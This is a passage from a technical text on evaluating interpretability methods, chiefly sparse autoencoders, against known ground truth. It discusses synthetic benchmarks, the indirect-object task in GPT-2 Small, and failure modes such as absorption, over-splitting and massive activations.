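When a search for a risk direction finds nothing, the researcher can't tell whether the network has no such representation or the method missed it. The researcher can therefore try the method on a case where the answer is already known. The worked example with prize size was a small such test. We knew that the two activation entries contained *y*, so the poor result from PCA was a failure of the method.

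Researchers can test a method on artificial activations that they generate from variables they chose. They then know the true variables exactly, but the activations may not resemble those of a real network. They can also test the method on a real network performing a task whose mechanism someone has already traced, but if that earlier analysis was wrong, the variables they treat as true may be wrong too.

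### Activations built from known features

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) used artificial data in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. For each sample, they drew *n* = 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, kept the *k* largest and set the rest to zero. The resulting vector, *z*, contains the true features. They then used a random matrix *A* to compress *z* into an activation *y* = *Az* with *m* dimensions. Two simulated networks with the same *z* but different matrices represent the same features in different arrangements.

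The researchers measured how similar the two networks were, for instance by the $R^2$ of a linear regression from one network's activations to the other's. For independent random matrices that map *n* features to *m* dimensions, the expected value is about *m*/*n*. According to a bound from compressed sensing, an unrestricted decoder needs roughly *k* ln(*n*/*k*) dimensions to recover *k* active features exactly, up to an unknown constant. Ignoring the constant, 2 active features out of 1,000 require about 12 dimensions, where the expected similarity is only 0.01. With 64 active features, the threshold is about 176 dimensions and the expected similarity is 0.18. Two networks with identical features can therefore appear almost unrelated by this measure even when all the features are recoverable.

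CCA is invariant to changes of coordinates, but it has the same problem when comparing the networks because the two matrices preserve different *m*-dimensional subspaces of the feature space. The average squared canonical correlation is again about *m*/*n*. Liu and colleagues also found that networks that shared only some of their features sometimes scored higher than more heavily compressed networks that shared all of them.

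They then tested whether SAEs could undo the compression, with 1,024 features of which 32 or 64 were active. The supervised version trained a compression matrix *D* and an encoder *E* together to minimise

$$\|z - \mathrm{TopK}_k(E D z)\|^2$$

where TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the others to zero. The activations are *y* = *Dz*, so this training used the true features and also shaped the activations to make those features recoverable. The unsupervised version had access only to finished activations and minimised

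$$\|y - D_u\,\mathrm{TopK}_k(E_u\, y)\|^2$$

The threshold is about 111 dimensions for 32 active features and 177 for 64. Above it, the features that the supervised SAE recovered from one network predicted the other network's activations with an $R^2$ near 1. The raw activations were much less similar, and their similarity fell further as compression increased. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate unsupervised SAE on each network, and the latents of one predicted those of the other almost as well as in the supervised case. Below the threshold, all the scores got worse.

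This is encouraging for SAEs, but the conditions were favourable. The unsupervised SAEs had as many latents as there were features, and the researchers set *k* to its true value. Nobody knows either number for a language model. The features were also nearly binary, because the 64 largest of 1,024 such random numbers are typically all above 0.93. A rate of risky choices varies more smoothly. The score is also an average over all 1,024 features, so an SAE could completely miss the one feature someone was looking for and lose only about 0.001.

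### One target in the same simulation

In this study, "supervised" means supervised on all the features at once. A researcher with a single target would train a linear probe or, equivalently, run CCA with one reference column. The simulation's assumptions limit how well that can work. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a linear read-out recovers feature *i* with an $R^2$ equal to the *i*-th diagonal entry of the projection matrix onto the *m*-dimensional row space of *A*. Those entries sum to *m*, so the average $R^2$ over all *n* features is *m*/*n*, however the network arranges them.

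With 111 dimensions and 1,024 features, the average squared correlation is 0.11, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, and more data won't raise it. The rest of the read-out's variance is interference from other features. A feature can therefore be fully recoverable and still have a weak canonical correlation. With 32 active features, the typical read-out is about two standard deviations higher when its feature is on than when it is off, so a simple nonlinear step such as a cut-off separates the two cases fairly well.

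The problem is less severe on a well-designed set of prompts. If every prompt describes a gamble and the prompts differ mainly in riskiness, risk accounts for a much larger share of the variance than any one feature does in the simulation.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs real activations, but with synthetic activations they can also check whether it found the right features. The benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs latents with true features so that their directions match as well as possible, then averages the cosine similarities of the pairs. It also counts the distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent and divides by the number of latents. This ratio falls when many latents match the same feature. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a synthetic model with 16,384 known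 features to test whether SAEs that score high on common benchmarks also recover the features accurately.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct much of its input while recovering few of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. Three popular SAE designs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them in the setting the paper calls "constant". A partial match in such a test may not indicate recovery, because even a dictionary of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions will usually contain one with a cosine similarity of about 0.36 to any given feature.

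The compressed-sensing formula gives a minimum of about 101 dimensions for 20 active features out of 3,200, so this test was at the threshold. That may have made it unusually hard, though the TopK SAE still succeeded. This success and the one in Liu and colleagues' simulation both came from TopK SAEs with the correct number of active latents. The correct number isn't enough on its own, because the three failed designs also had it as a target.

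Real features are also not independent. For example, a text about roulette is always about gambling. Plascencia (2026) tested such nested features in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The 200 separately trained SAEs reconstructed their inputs nearly perfectly, but none recovered the full dictionary. The median cosine similarity between a feature and its best match was 0.5 to 0.7, below the 0.95 required for recovery, and about ten times too many latents were active. These SAEs covered only 10 of the 165 combinations of settings in the planned experiment, so SAEs with other settings may do better. Still, good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE contains a latent for the variable one cares about.

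### A task with a known mechanism

Before these simulations, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had tried to set up a test with known answers in a real language model, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and a task called indirect object identification, in which the correct continuation of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" is "Mary".

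In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how the model does this. Some attention heads detect which name occurs twice and where. Others use this information to suppress attention to the repeated name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John) and which of the two comes first.

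They then computed one vector for each value of each attribute. For "Mary" as the indirect object it is

$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

where *a* is the activation at some point in the network. In practice this means averaging the activations over all prompts in which Mary is the indirect object and subtracting the overall average. Together the vectors form a supervised dictionary, which approximates any activation as the overall average plus one vector for each of the three attributes.

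These vectors are encoding patterns, like a difference in means, so if two attributes were correlated, the vectors for one would partly reflect the other. Makelov and colleagues avoided this by choosing the names and their order independently. For correlated attributes, they recommend a least-squares regression that predicts the activations from the attributes, the reverse of a probe. They also show that, with unlimited data, the vectors for an attribute are all zero exactly when a linear classifier can't predict the attribute better than always guessing its most common value.

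Using the first, second and third names in the prompts as the attributes approximated the model's behaviour poorly, although this choice seems equally natural. This is useful because it shows that a bad guess about the variables can be detected from a poor approximation.

### Approximation, control and interpretability

Makelov and colleagues put the supervised dictionary and the SAEs through three tests.

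The test of approximation replaces activations with their reconstructions while the model runs. On normal runs, the score (logit) for the correct name is about 3.3 higher on average than the score for the other name. A reconstruction is sufficient if it preserves this difference. It is also necessary if the rest of the activation contains nothing useful, in which case removing the reconstruction should reduce the difference as much as replacing the activation with its average does.

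In the test of control, the researchers edited one attribute. To change Mary to Mike, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the vector for Mike. They then compared the model's next word with the one it produced when they inserted the real activation from a prompt containing Mike. An SAE has no ready-made latent for either name, so for each prompt they searched for the latents to remove and add that would bring the activation closest to the real one. This search avoids penalising an SAE for dividing up the information in an unexpected way.

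A large enough SAE could pass this test without separating the attributes if it had a separate latent for every combination of names and order. Swapping one latent would then make any edit. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

The interpretability test compared the prompts that activate a latent with simple descriptions such as "the indirect object is Mary". The F1 score for each description combines the share of the latent's active prompts that fit it with the share of fitting prompts on which the latent is active. A further test repeated the edits using only the latents with the best scores for the relevant attribute, to check whether the labels matched the latents' effects.

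The supervised dictionary's edits agreed with the real ones more than 80% of the time, except for edits to the subject, which often made little difference to the model's output anyway. SAEs trained on prompts from the task gave noticeably worse approximations. They could be used to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but only by changing more latents. Edits using SAEs trained on ordinary web text often had to change 32 or more latents to have a detectable effect, and sometimes discarded nearly the whole reconstruction.

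As a control, Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with the dictionary directions fixed at random values. These did much worse than the ordinary SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as the ones trained on web text, so for this purpose the directions learned from web text were no better than random ones. The researchers hadn't tuned their SAEs thoroughly, though, so the gap partly reflected how they had trained and chosen them.

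### Occlusion and over-splitting

One of the failures that matter when looking for a particular variable is occlusion, in which an SAE learns latents for one variable but misses another that the network also uses, because the first variable's vectors are slightly larger. One attention head in GPT-2 Small uses the names of both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either from its input changes the score difference by about 0.5. Across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties, the SAEs found latents with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the indirect objects but never for more than 10% of the subjects.

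The vectors for the indirect objects were only a little longer than those for the subjects. To test whether this difference was the cause, the researchers subtracted part of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and trained new SAEs. The more they subtracted, the more subjects the SAEs found. An artificial model with random features of similar lengths showed the same effect. This makes sense because leaving out a short vector adds little to the reconstruction error, which SAEs are trained to reduce. A probe trained on the subject's name would not have this problem, since reconstruction error plays no part in its training.

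In over-splitting, an SAE divides a simple variable among many latents. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs used ten or more latents for it. Each latent was active on a small group of prompts with the same order. These groups hardly overlapped and had no clear meaning.

When a variable is spread across many latents, checking them one at a time can miss it. Suppose half the prompts have a property, and each of ten latents is active on a different tenth of those prompts. Each latent has a correlation of only about 0.23 with the property and an F1 score of about 0.18, but the sum of all ten identifies it perfectly. Fitting a read-out on many latents together and testing it on new data is therefore safer than looking for the single best latent.

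More data may not fix over-splitting. Makelov and colleagues found similar latents across random seeds and training sets, so chance doesn't fully explain the splitting. They also constructed activations from two overlapping clusters and showed that, even with unlimited data, an SAE with enough latents can reach a lower training loss by splitting the clusters than by using one latent for each. They point out that the SAE isn't necessarily wrong in such a case, because a two-valued variable may not be part of the most compact description of the activations. The next section returns to splitting and the related problem of absorption in large dictionaries.

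### How much of the gap remained

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published a revised paper under the same title, using newer SAE designs and selecting SAEs for editing more carefully, which made a large difference. When an edit could change only two latents, the same as the number of vectors a supervised edit changes, standard SAEs were still clearly worse than the supervised dictionary. But gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from its value, came close to the supervised dictionary, and TopK SAEs were better still. Editing with the latents that had the most suitable labels was somewhat less successful than editing with latents found by an unrestricted search.

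The original conclusion that SAEs fall short for control was therefore partly due to the particular SAEs tested. However, the researchers trained the improved SAEs on prompts from the task and set the TopK SAEs to use three latents per activation, matching the number of attributes. To choose which latents to edit, they also used a second prompt in which only the desired attribute had changed. The training used no labels, but someone who didn't already know the variables could not have done all this.

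Results on two further tasks fit this reading. In one, GPT-2 Small completes the end year of an event that began in, say, 1714. With SAEs trained on the task, exchanging two latents gave the same prediction as the real activation 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. The other task used a small model and SAEs that were both trained on general children's stories. The prompt mentions a child's favourite animals and sport, and the researchers tried to change one of them. The supervised dictionary worked well, but changing up to eight SAE latents did not reproduce its full effect.

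Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to other models in *SAGE*. Since most tasks have no published account of their mechanism, they needed a way to find where in the network an attribute is active. They used attribution patching, which takes two prompts that differ in one attribute and estimates the effect of exchanging an activation as

$$(a_{\mathrm{changed}} - a_{\mathrm{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

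where *L* is the difference between the scores of the two candidate answers. A few runs of the model give this estimate for every connection in the network. To avoid training new SAEs for each attention head, they adapted publicly available ones trained on the residual stream, the running total to which each head adds its output. They selected the latents that pointed in a similar direction to the head's output and recalculated their values by least squares.

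On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, supervised edits succeeded more than 90% of the time. Edits with the public SAEs did poorly, and for the subject and the order, even 16 changes barely affected the model's predictions. Another task had the model continue a repeated pattern of names. On Gemma-2-2B, which is about twenty times larger than GPT-2 Small, SAE edits with 16 changes succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, compared with more than 80% for supervised edits. The SAE with 65,000 latents did better than the one with 16,000.

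Some of this shortfall may come from adapting the reconstructions, since the SAEs were not trained on the outputs of individual heads. But the children's-story experiment applied SAEs directly to the activations they were trained on and still found a gap. The remaining gap therefore seems to depend mainly on the training data. SAEs trained on a narrow task can nearly match a supervised dictionary for that task, but general-purpose SAEs did not do so in any of these tests. The largest model tested was Gemma-2-2B, so the tests don't show whether much larger dictionaries on today's models would do better.

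### Variables nobody has specified

All of these tests depend on the researchers' own list of variables. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation could undervalue an SAE that describes the task in another equally valid way. Letting the search choose the latents reduces this problem, but each edit is still meant to change one of the listed attributes. If the approximation test shows that three attributes preserve nearly all of the score difference, little else can matter for choosing between the two names. The network may still represent other things that this task doesn't involve.

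The listed variables are also easier to study than a tendency to gamble. The names and their order are properties of the input, and the model has to compute which name occurs only once. No comparable account exists of how a language model comes to prefer risky gambles. A supervised dictionary built from measured rates of risky choice would still be useful for comparison, but it could not serve as a known answer, because the researcher is trying to find out whether the network represents that rate.

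These tests don't give a detection rate that carries over to unknown variables. In a single attention head, the same SAEs found most of the indirect objects but few of the subjects, although the network relied on both. Someone who doesn't know what a layer contains can't know whether the next variable will be like the indirect objects, which were mostly found, or the subjects, which were mostly missed.

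## Audits of features learned without a target

Nobody has a list of the true variables for most activations of a large language model. Researchers can still audit an SAE, for instance by training it twice and comparing the latents, or by checking the latents against an easily labelled property, such as the first letter of a word. Through these audits, they have found several ways that a method trained only to reconstruct activations can miss the variable someone wants or split it across latents.

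### Large and small variance

In the attention head from the previous section, the SAEs failed to find most of the subjects because the vectors for the indirect objects were slightly longer. Vector lengths can differ much more than this, even between variables that a network needs equally.

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to report two yes-or-no properties of strings of binary digits. The easy property was a linear function of the digits, and the hard one was highly nonlinear. The network learned both perfectly, even for strings it hadn't seen in training. Yet in the last layer before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

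The leading principal components separated the strings by the easy property but barely separated them by the hard one. An SAE trained on this layer could in principle fail to represent the hard property and still explain 95% of the variance. A linear probe would find the hard property, because the network's output step is a linear classifier and the layer must therefore contain a direction that reads out the property without error.

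The bias has more than one cause. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned early end up with more variance. When the researchers trained the network on the hard property first, the gap in variance narrowed but didn't close. A network may also compute a nonlinear function in several ways that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads the variance over more dimensions. Features that are common in the training data also get more variance. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, the type of network behind language models.

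This is discouraging for the gambling example. The prompt states the size of the prize, but an appetite for risk presumably depends on prizes and probabilities in a more complicated way, so it may well resemble the hard property.

### Massive activations

In some language models, a single direction contains nearly all the variance in activations and has little to do with the content of the text. Early layers write extremely large values into a few entries of the activation at a few positions, often the first token. These massive activations cause later tokens to attend heavily to those positions. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models.

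This makes the usual measure of reconstruction misleading. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance, and call everything outside PC1 the content. The unexplained share *U* then splits into

$$U_{\text{total}} = w_1\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and the total error is about $1-w_1$ times the content error. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, $1-w_1$ is about 1/890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

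Delisle and Tan also trained several SAEs on each model from different random starting points. They ranked the latents by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's text predictions. A latent counted as matched if some direction in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. In GPT-2, the most important latents recurred less often than randomly chosen ones, though one would expect them to recur most reliably. An average of 47 of the 50 most important had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

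This happens because an SAE can rebuild a signal along one direction in many ways. Let *v* be the direction of PC1 and *u* a direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. A single latent along *v* can rebuild the signal, but so can two latents along $(v+u)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt{2}$, because their *u* components cancel. TopK training limits only the number of active latents, so it does not favour the single latent over the pair when there is room for both. Different starting points therefore lead to different groups of latents. Removing one latent of the pair leaves an unwanted *u* component, which disturbs the model. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked this, removing only the part of a top latent's contribution outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% of the damage. So these latents ranked highly mostly because removing them left components outside PC1 that no longer cancelled.

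The pair's values also have a larger sum. To rebuild a signal of length 1, the two latents must each have the value $1/\sqrt{2}$, for a total of 1.41 instead of 1. A penalty on the sum of the values should therefore favour the single latent. Adding such a penalty on GPT-2 raised the matched share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. The mechanism can't be quite that simple, though, because the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 also rose, from 65 to 1,307, and most of these now recurred between runs. SAEs with the older ReLU design, which includes such a penalty, had matches for at least 95% of the top 50 in all eight models on which Delisle and Tan trained them.

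Their main repair is to remove PC1 before training:

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v$$

where *x* is an activation with the mean subtracted. The SAE learns to rebuild *x′*, and the researchers then add the missing component back. In the affected models, the matched share of the top 50 rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. The content error fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models. For an existing SAE, simply leaving latents aligned with PC1 out of the ranking achieved similar agreement without retraining.

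The repair doesn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, since the matched share across all latents stayed between 44% and 68%. The two Gemma-2 models, which had the smallest shares of variance on PC1, never had the problem at the top of the ranking. Some public SAEs also largely avoid the misleading score because their developers normalised the activations first.

CCA is less vulnerable to massive activations because it whitens the data. Delisle and Tan tried a form of whitening before SAE training on Qwen, and it reduced the content error by 39%, slightly more than their own repair did with the same number of coefficients.

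### Splitting and absorption

Even when an SAE keeps all the relevant information, it may not have a single latent for the variable. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with linear probes for the first letter of a word. One SAE split the letter L into two latents, one for words starting with a lowercase "l" and one for words starting with a capital.

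Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, since both pieces are easy to recognise and together cover the letter. Having many pieces is more troublesome. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general, although the general category may be what matters for the model's behaviour.

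Absorption is harder to notice. One of the Gemma SAEs has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is active on most such words but not on "short", where a more specific latent has absorbed the feature and is active instead. The second latent's direction includes a component of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues set this latent to zero, the model became much worse at naming the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction beforehand.

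This lowers the sparsity penalty. Let *g* be the direction for "starts with S" and *s* the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The word "short" has the activation *g* + *s*. With a separate latent for each feature, two latents must be active, and the penalty is 2 (the sum of each latent's value times the length of its direction, as defined in the first section). A single latent with the direction *g* + *s* reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The general latent can then be inactive on "short" without making the reconstruction worse.

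Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one feature, present in 5% of the samples, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped activating whenever the rarer one was present, which was a fifth of the cases it should have covered.

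That latent would still have a correlation of 0.87 with its feature, so someone who ranked latents by correlation with a target would probably consider it a good match. If roulette always involves risk, a latent for risky gambles could fail in the same way on every prompt about roulette. The missed cases may not form such a neat category. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes them as arbitrary and gives the example of a latent that responds to 95% of the words starting with S. A read-out fitted on many latents can compensate by also giving weight to the latent specific to roulette, provided the fitting data include enough prompts about roulette.

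Absorption occurred in all of the hundreds of language-model SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested, and no single latent matched the probes on average. SAEs with more latents, or with fewer active at a time, showed more absorption. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly replaces it. It also requires a probe for comparison, so it works only for labelled variables.

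### Different sizes give different units

One response to feature splitting is to look for the right dictionary size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) examined whether SAEs of increasing size converge on one complete set of indivisible units. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, and two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

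Their first method, stitching, inserts a latent from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so the reconstruction now includes it twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE generally improved the reconstruction, and more similar ones generally harmed it. Small SAEs therefore leave some features out entirely and group others more coarsely.

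However, some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, so a larger SAE isn't simply a finer version of a small one. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can represent each colour and each shape separately, with two active for a blue square, while nine latents can represent each combination with only one active at a time. The pressure towards sparsity can therefore favour combinations even when colour and shape are independent, and a large dictionary has enough latents to represent them.

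"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are combinations of other features by training a second SAE on the first one's decoder directions. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into components that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Such components resembled the latents of smaller SAEs.

A variable such as expected value may be missing from a small dictionary and appear only combined with other things in a large one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When the task is to track a behavioural variable, the final choice needs testing on new prompts, because each additional dictionary is another chance to find a latent that correlates with the variable by luck.

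### Agreement between training runs

The studies of run-to-run consistency keep the model, the data and the dictionary size fixed and change only the random starting point. Latents have no fixed order, so a standard algorithm first pairs them one-to-one across runs to maximise their average cosine similarity.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared between SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 30% between SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Adding more seeds reduced the proportion of unmatched latents only slowly.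 With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Some unshared latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well where it would be active. A single run evidently misses some features that another run would find. However, shared latents had better descriptions on average.

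Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They argue that papers should report consistency routinely, and propose averaging the similarities of the pairs instead of applying a cut-off. For two dictionaries with *m* directions each, $a_i$ and $a'_i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\!\left(a_i,\, a'_{\sigma(i)}\right)\right|$$

where σ is a one-to-one pairing. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored about 0.80. Two dictionaries of random directions would score roughly 0.15.

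An average of 0.80 can coexist with many poor matches, but that doesn't fully reconcile the two studies, because about 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They also found that TopK SAEs were among the most consistent designs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than ReLU SAEs, even with the same number of active latents. The studies used different parts of the network and different dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave each design its highest consistency, so their 0.80 is better evidence of what is achievable than of how consistent a typical published SAE is.

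Latents that were active more often were much more consistent. In the TopK SAEs, the least frequently active group of latents had an average similarity of 0.51 to their partners, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group. Latents for unusual behaviour may therefore be less consistent, since a latent for chasing losses at a casino, for example, would be active on very little ordinary text.

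Song and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions two TopK SAEs must find the same dictionary, apart from order and scale. Both SAEs must reconstruct the activations perfectly, the data must contain enough combinations of features, and different sparse combinations must never produce the same activation. They also simulated a dictionary that was too large, with 160 latents for 80 true features. The learned directions matched the true ones with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the surplus latents gave several good candidates for each feature. Two runs can therefore disagree even when their latents are accurate. They may well also agree on a latent with the same gap, because absorption reduces the training loss.

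In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that, even with perfect reconstruction, two latents can have identical directions and never be active together, or have directions at right angles and always be active together. If a second SAE splits a latent into four equally strong pieces with the same direction, each piece has a cosine similarity to the original of 1 by direction but only 0.5 by activation. For a behavioural target, comparing the latents' values on the relevant prompts seems more useful than comparing their directions.

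*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests that two SAE runs often find the same region of activation space but divide it into different latents. Across many models and SAE designs, the latents that recurred between runs carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction. The others had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, but they were concentrated in low-dimensional subspaces that did recur. A read-out fitted on a group of latents may therefore agree between runs even if no single latent does.

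### Graded and curved variables

A region might lack a natural division because the variable is continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B represents days of the week, years, temperatures and colours in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They found that the activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. The days, for example, formed a loop.

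An SAE can represent a loop with a small fixed group of latents that span its plane. Because latents can't be negative, four of them, two for each axis, would cover the plane, with up to two active at a time. But seven latents, one for each day of the week, can reconstruct the seven points with only one active at a time, so sparsity favours the larger number of latents, as with the blue square. Bhalla and colleagues call it shattering when each latent covers a separate stretch of the curve, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap.

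One study trained SAEs of five designs on one layer of a model and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each manifold. On average, the number was well above the manifold's dimension, which the researchers interpret as dilution. In the manifold for calendar years, many latents responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others carried information about the decade.

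As with over-splitting, checking such latents one at a time can miss the variable. Suppose risk varies evenly from 0 to 1 and each of ten latents is active over a different tenth of the range. The latent for the highest tenth has a correlation of 0.52 with risk. The latent for the range from 0.5 to 0.6 has a correlation of only 0.06, although it responds only to risk. The predictions of a regression on all ten latents have a correlation of 0.995 with risk.

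The same paper shows how much the choice of data matters for PCA. The curves first appeared in plots of the leading principal components. The researchers had written prompts that varied little except in the concept of interest, so that concept dominated the variance. PCA used no labels, but the design of the prompts singled out the concept much as labels would have.

The sine and cosine columns that allow CCA to find such a loop are only an option for a researcher who already suspects one.

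### Better dictionaries

Several of these problems depend on how people train SAEs, so better training may reduce them. In 2025, Bussmann and colleagues proposed Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. Because so few early latents must reconstruct the whole activation, this design should preserve general categories alongside specific ones. However, Bhalla and colleagues tested five designs, including this one, and found dilution on average across all five.

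Other researchers aim for consistency directly. One approach trains two SAEs in parallel and penalises differences between them, which doubles the cost. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each latent instead. If $e_i$ contains the encoder weights of latent *i* and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, they require

$$e_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

so that a latent which adds its own direction to an activation would also detect what it had added. In ordinary SAEs they found many latents for which this product was close to zero. These tended to have poor descriptions and no counterpart in other dictionaries. With the constraint, latents that never become active, about 20% of the total in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, almost disappeared. Reconstruction improved, and separate runs agreed more closely. The experiments covered only Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B.

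More consistent latents can still show absorption. With the directions *g* and *s* from the earlier example, the general latent could have encoder weights *g* − *s* and direction *g*, and the specific latent could have encoder weights *s* and direction *g* + *s*. Together they reconstruct both *g* and *g* + *s* perfectly, but the general latent does not activate on *g* + *s*. Both latents still satisfy the constraint, since (*g* − *s*) · *g* = 1 and *s* · (*g* + *s*) = 1.

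Some claims of improved consistency may also be artefacts. Archetypal SAEs restrict the directions geometrically to keep them stable across runs, but Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability to the runs' shared starting point.

### Finding variables nobody had labelled

The best argument for learning features without a target is that a probe, like a dictionary trained with labels, can only find what someone thought to label. Bhalla and colleagues provide an example. They wanted to find groups of latents that jointly represent one manifold, without saying in advance which manifolds to look for. They recorded whether each latent *i* was active ($s_i = 1$) or not ($s_i = -1$) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting magnets:

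$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent *i* is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if latents *i* and *j* are active together more often than the rest of the model predicts, and negative if they are active together less often. Latents that cover different stretches of the same curve have negative couplings, so strong couplings of either sign can indicate a shared manifold. On three known manifolds, the couplings clearly separated the groups, but the cosine similarity between directions did not.

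The method recovered groups of latents for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to one SAE without labels. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracked the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. Bhalla and colleagues describe such grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things at once make the couplings less clear.

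The new group is a good lead for someone who studies uncertainty, but it tracks a property of the text. It would take a labelled experiment to find out whether the group also varies with the model's own uncertainty, for instance with how often the model answers incorrectly.

Open-ended discovery can also help a researcher who already has a target. CCA returns a direction and a correlation but doesn't show what else the direction responds to. If the latents that correlate best with risky choices turn out to respond to large round sums of money, the researcher has found a confound they may not have thought to check for.

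## Correlational studies of agents and language models

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 search trained networks for internal representations that correlate with externally measured behaviour. Two compare the memory of navigating agents with the routes the agents take. The other two look for representations of exploration strategies and personality traits in language models. In all four, how to interpret a high correlation depends heavily on the controls.

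### Routes through a maze

In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, an agent moves through 10 × 10 mazes where obstacles fill about 30% of the cells. It sees only the 3 × 3 cells around it, so it needs memory. Its network keeps a vector of 128 numbers, updates it at every step and maps it linearly to scores for the four possible moves. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start with its memory intact and can try a shorter route. The agent reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes.

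*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* extends the experiment to video games, a second training algorithm and other recurrent networks, including Mamba, a newer design. The two studies share a first author and most of their methods, so the later one isn't an independent replication.

The target is the whole route. Routes differ in length, so the researchers turned each one into a 21 × 21 pixel image that is brightest along the route and darker with distance from it. The image's 441 brightness values form one row of the reference matrix. Similar routes give similar images, but would not give similar raw lists of coordinates.

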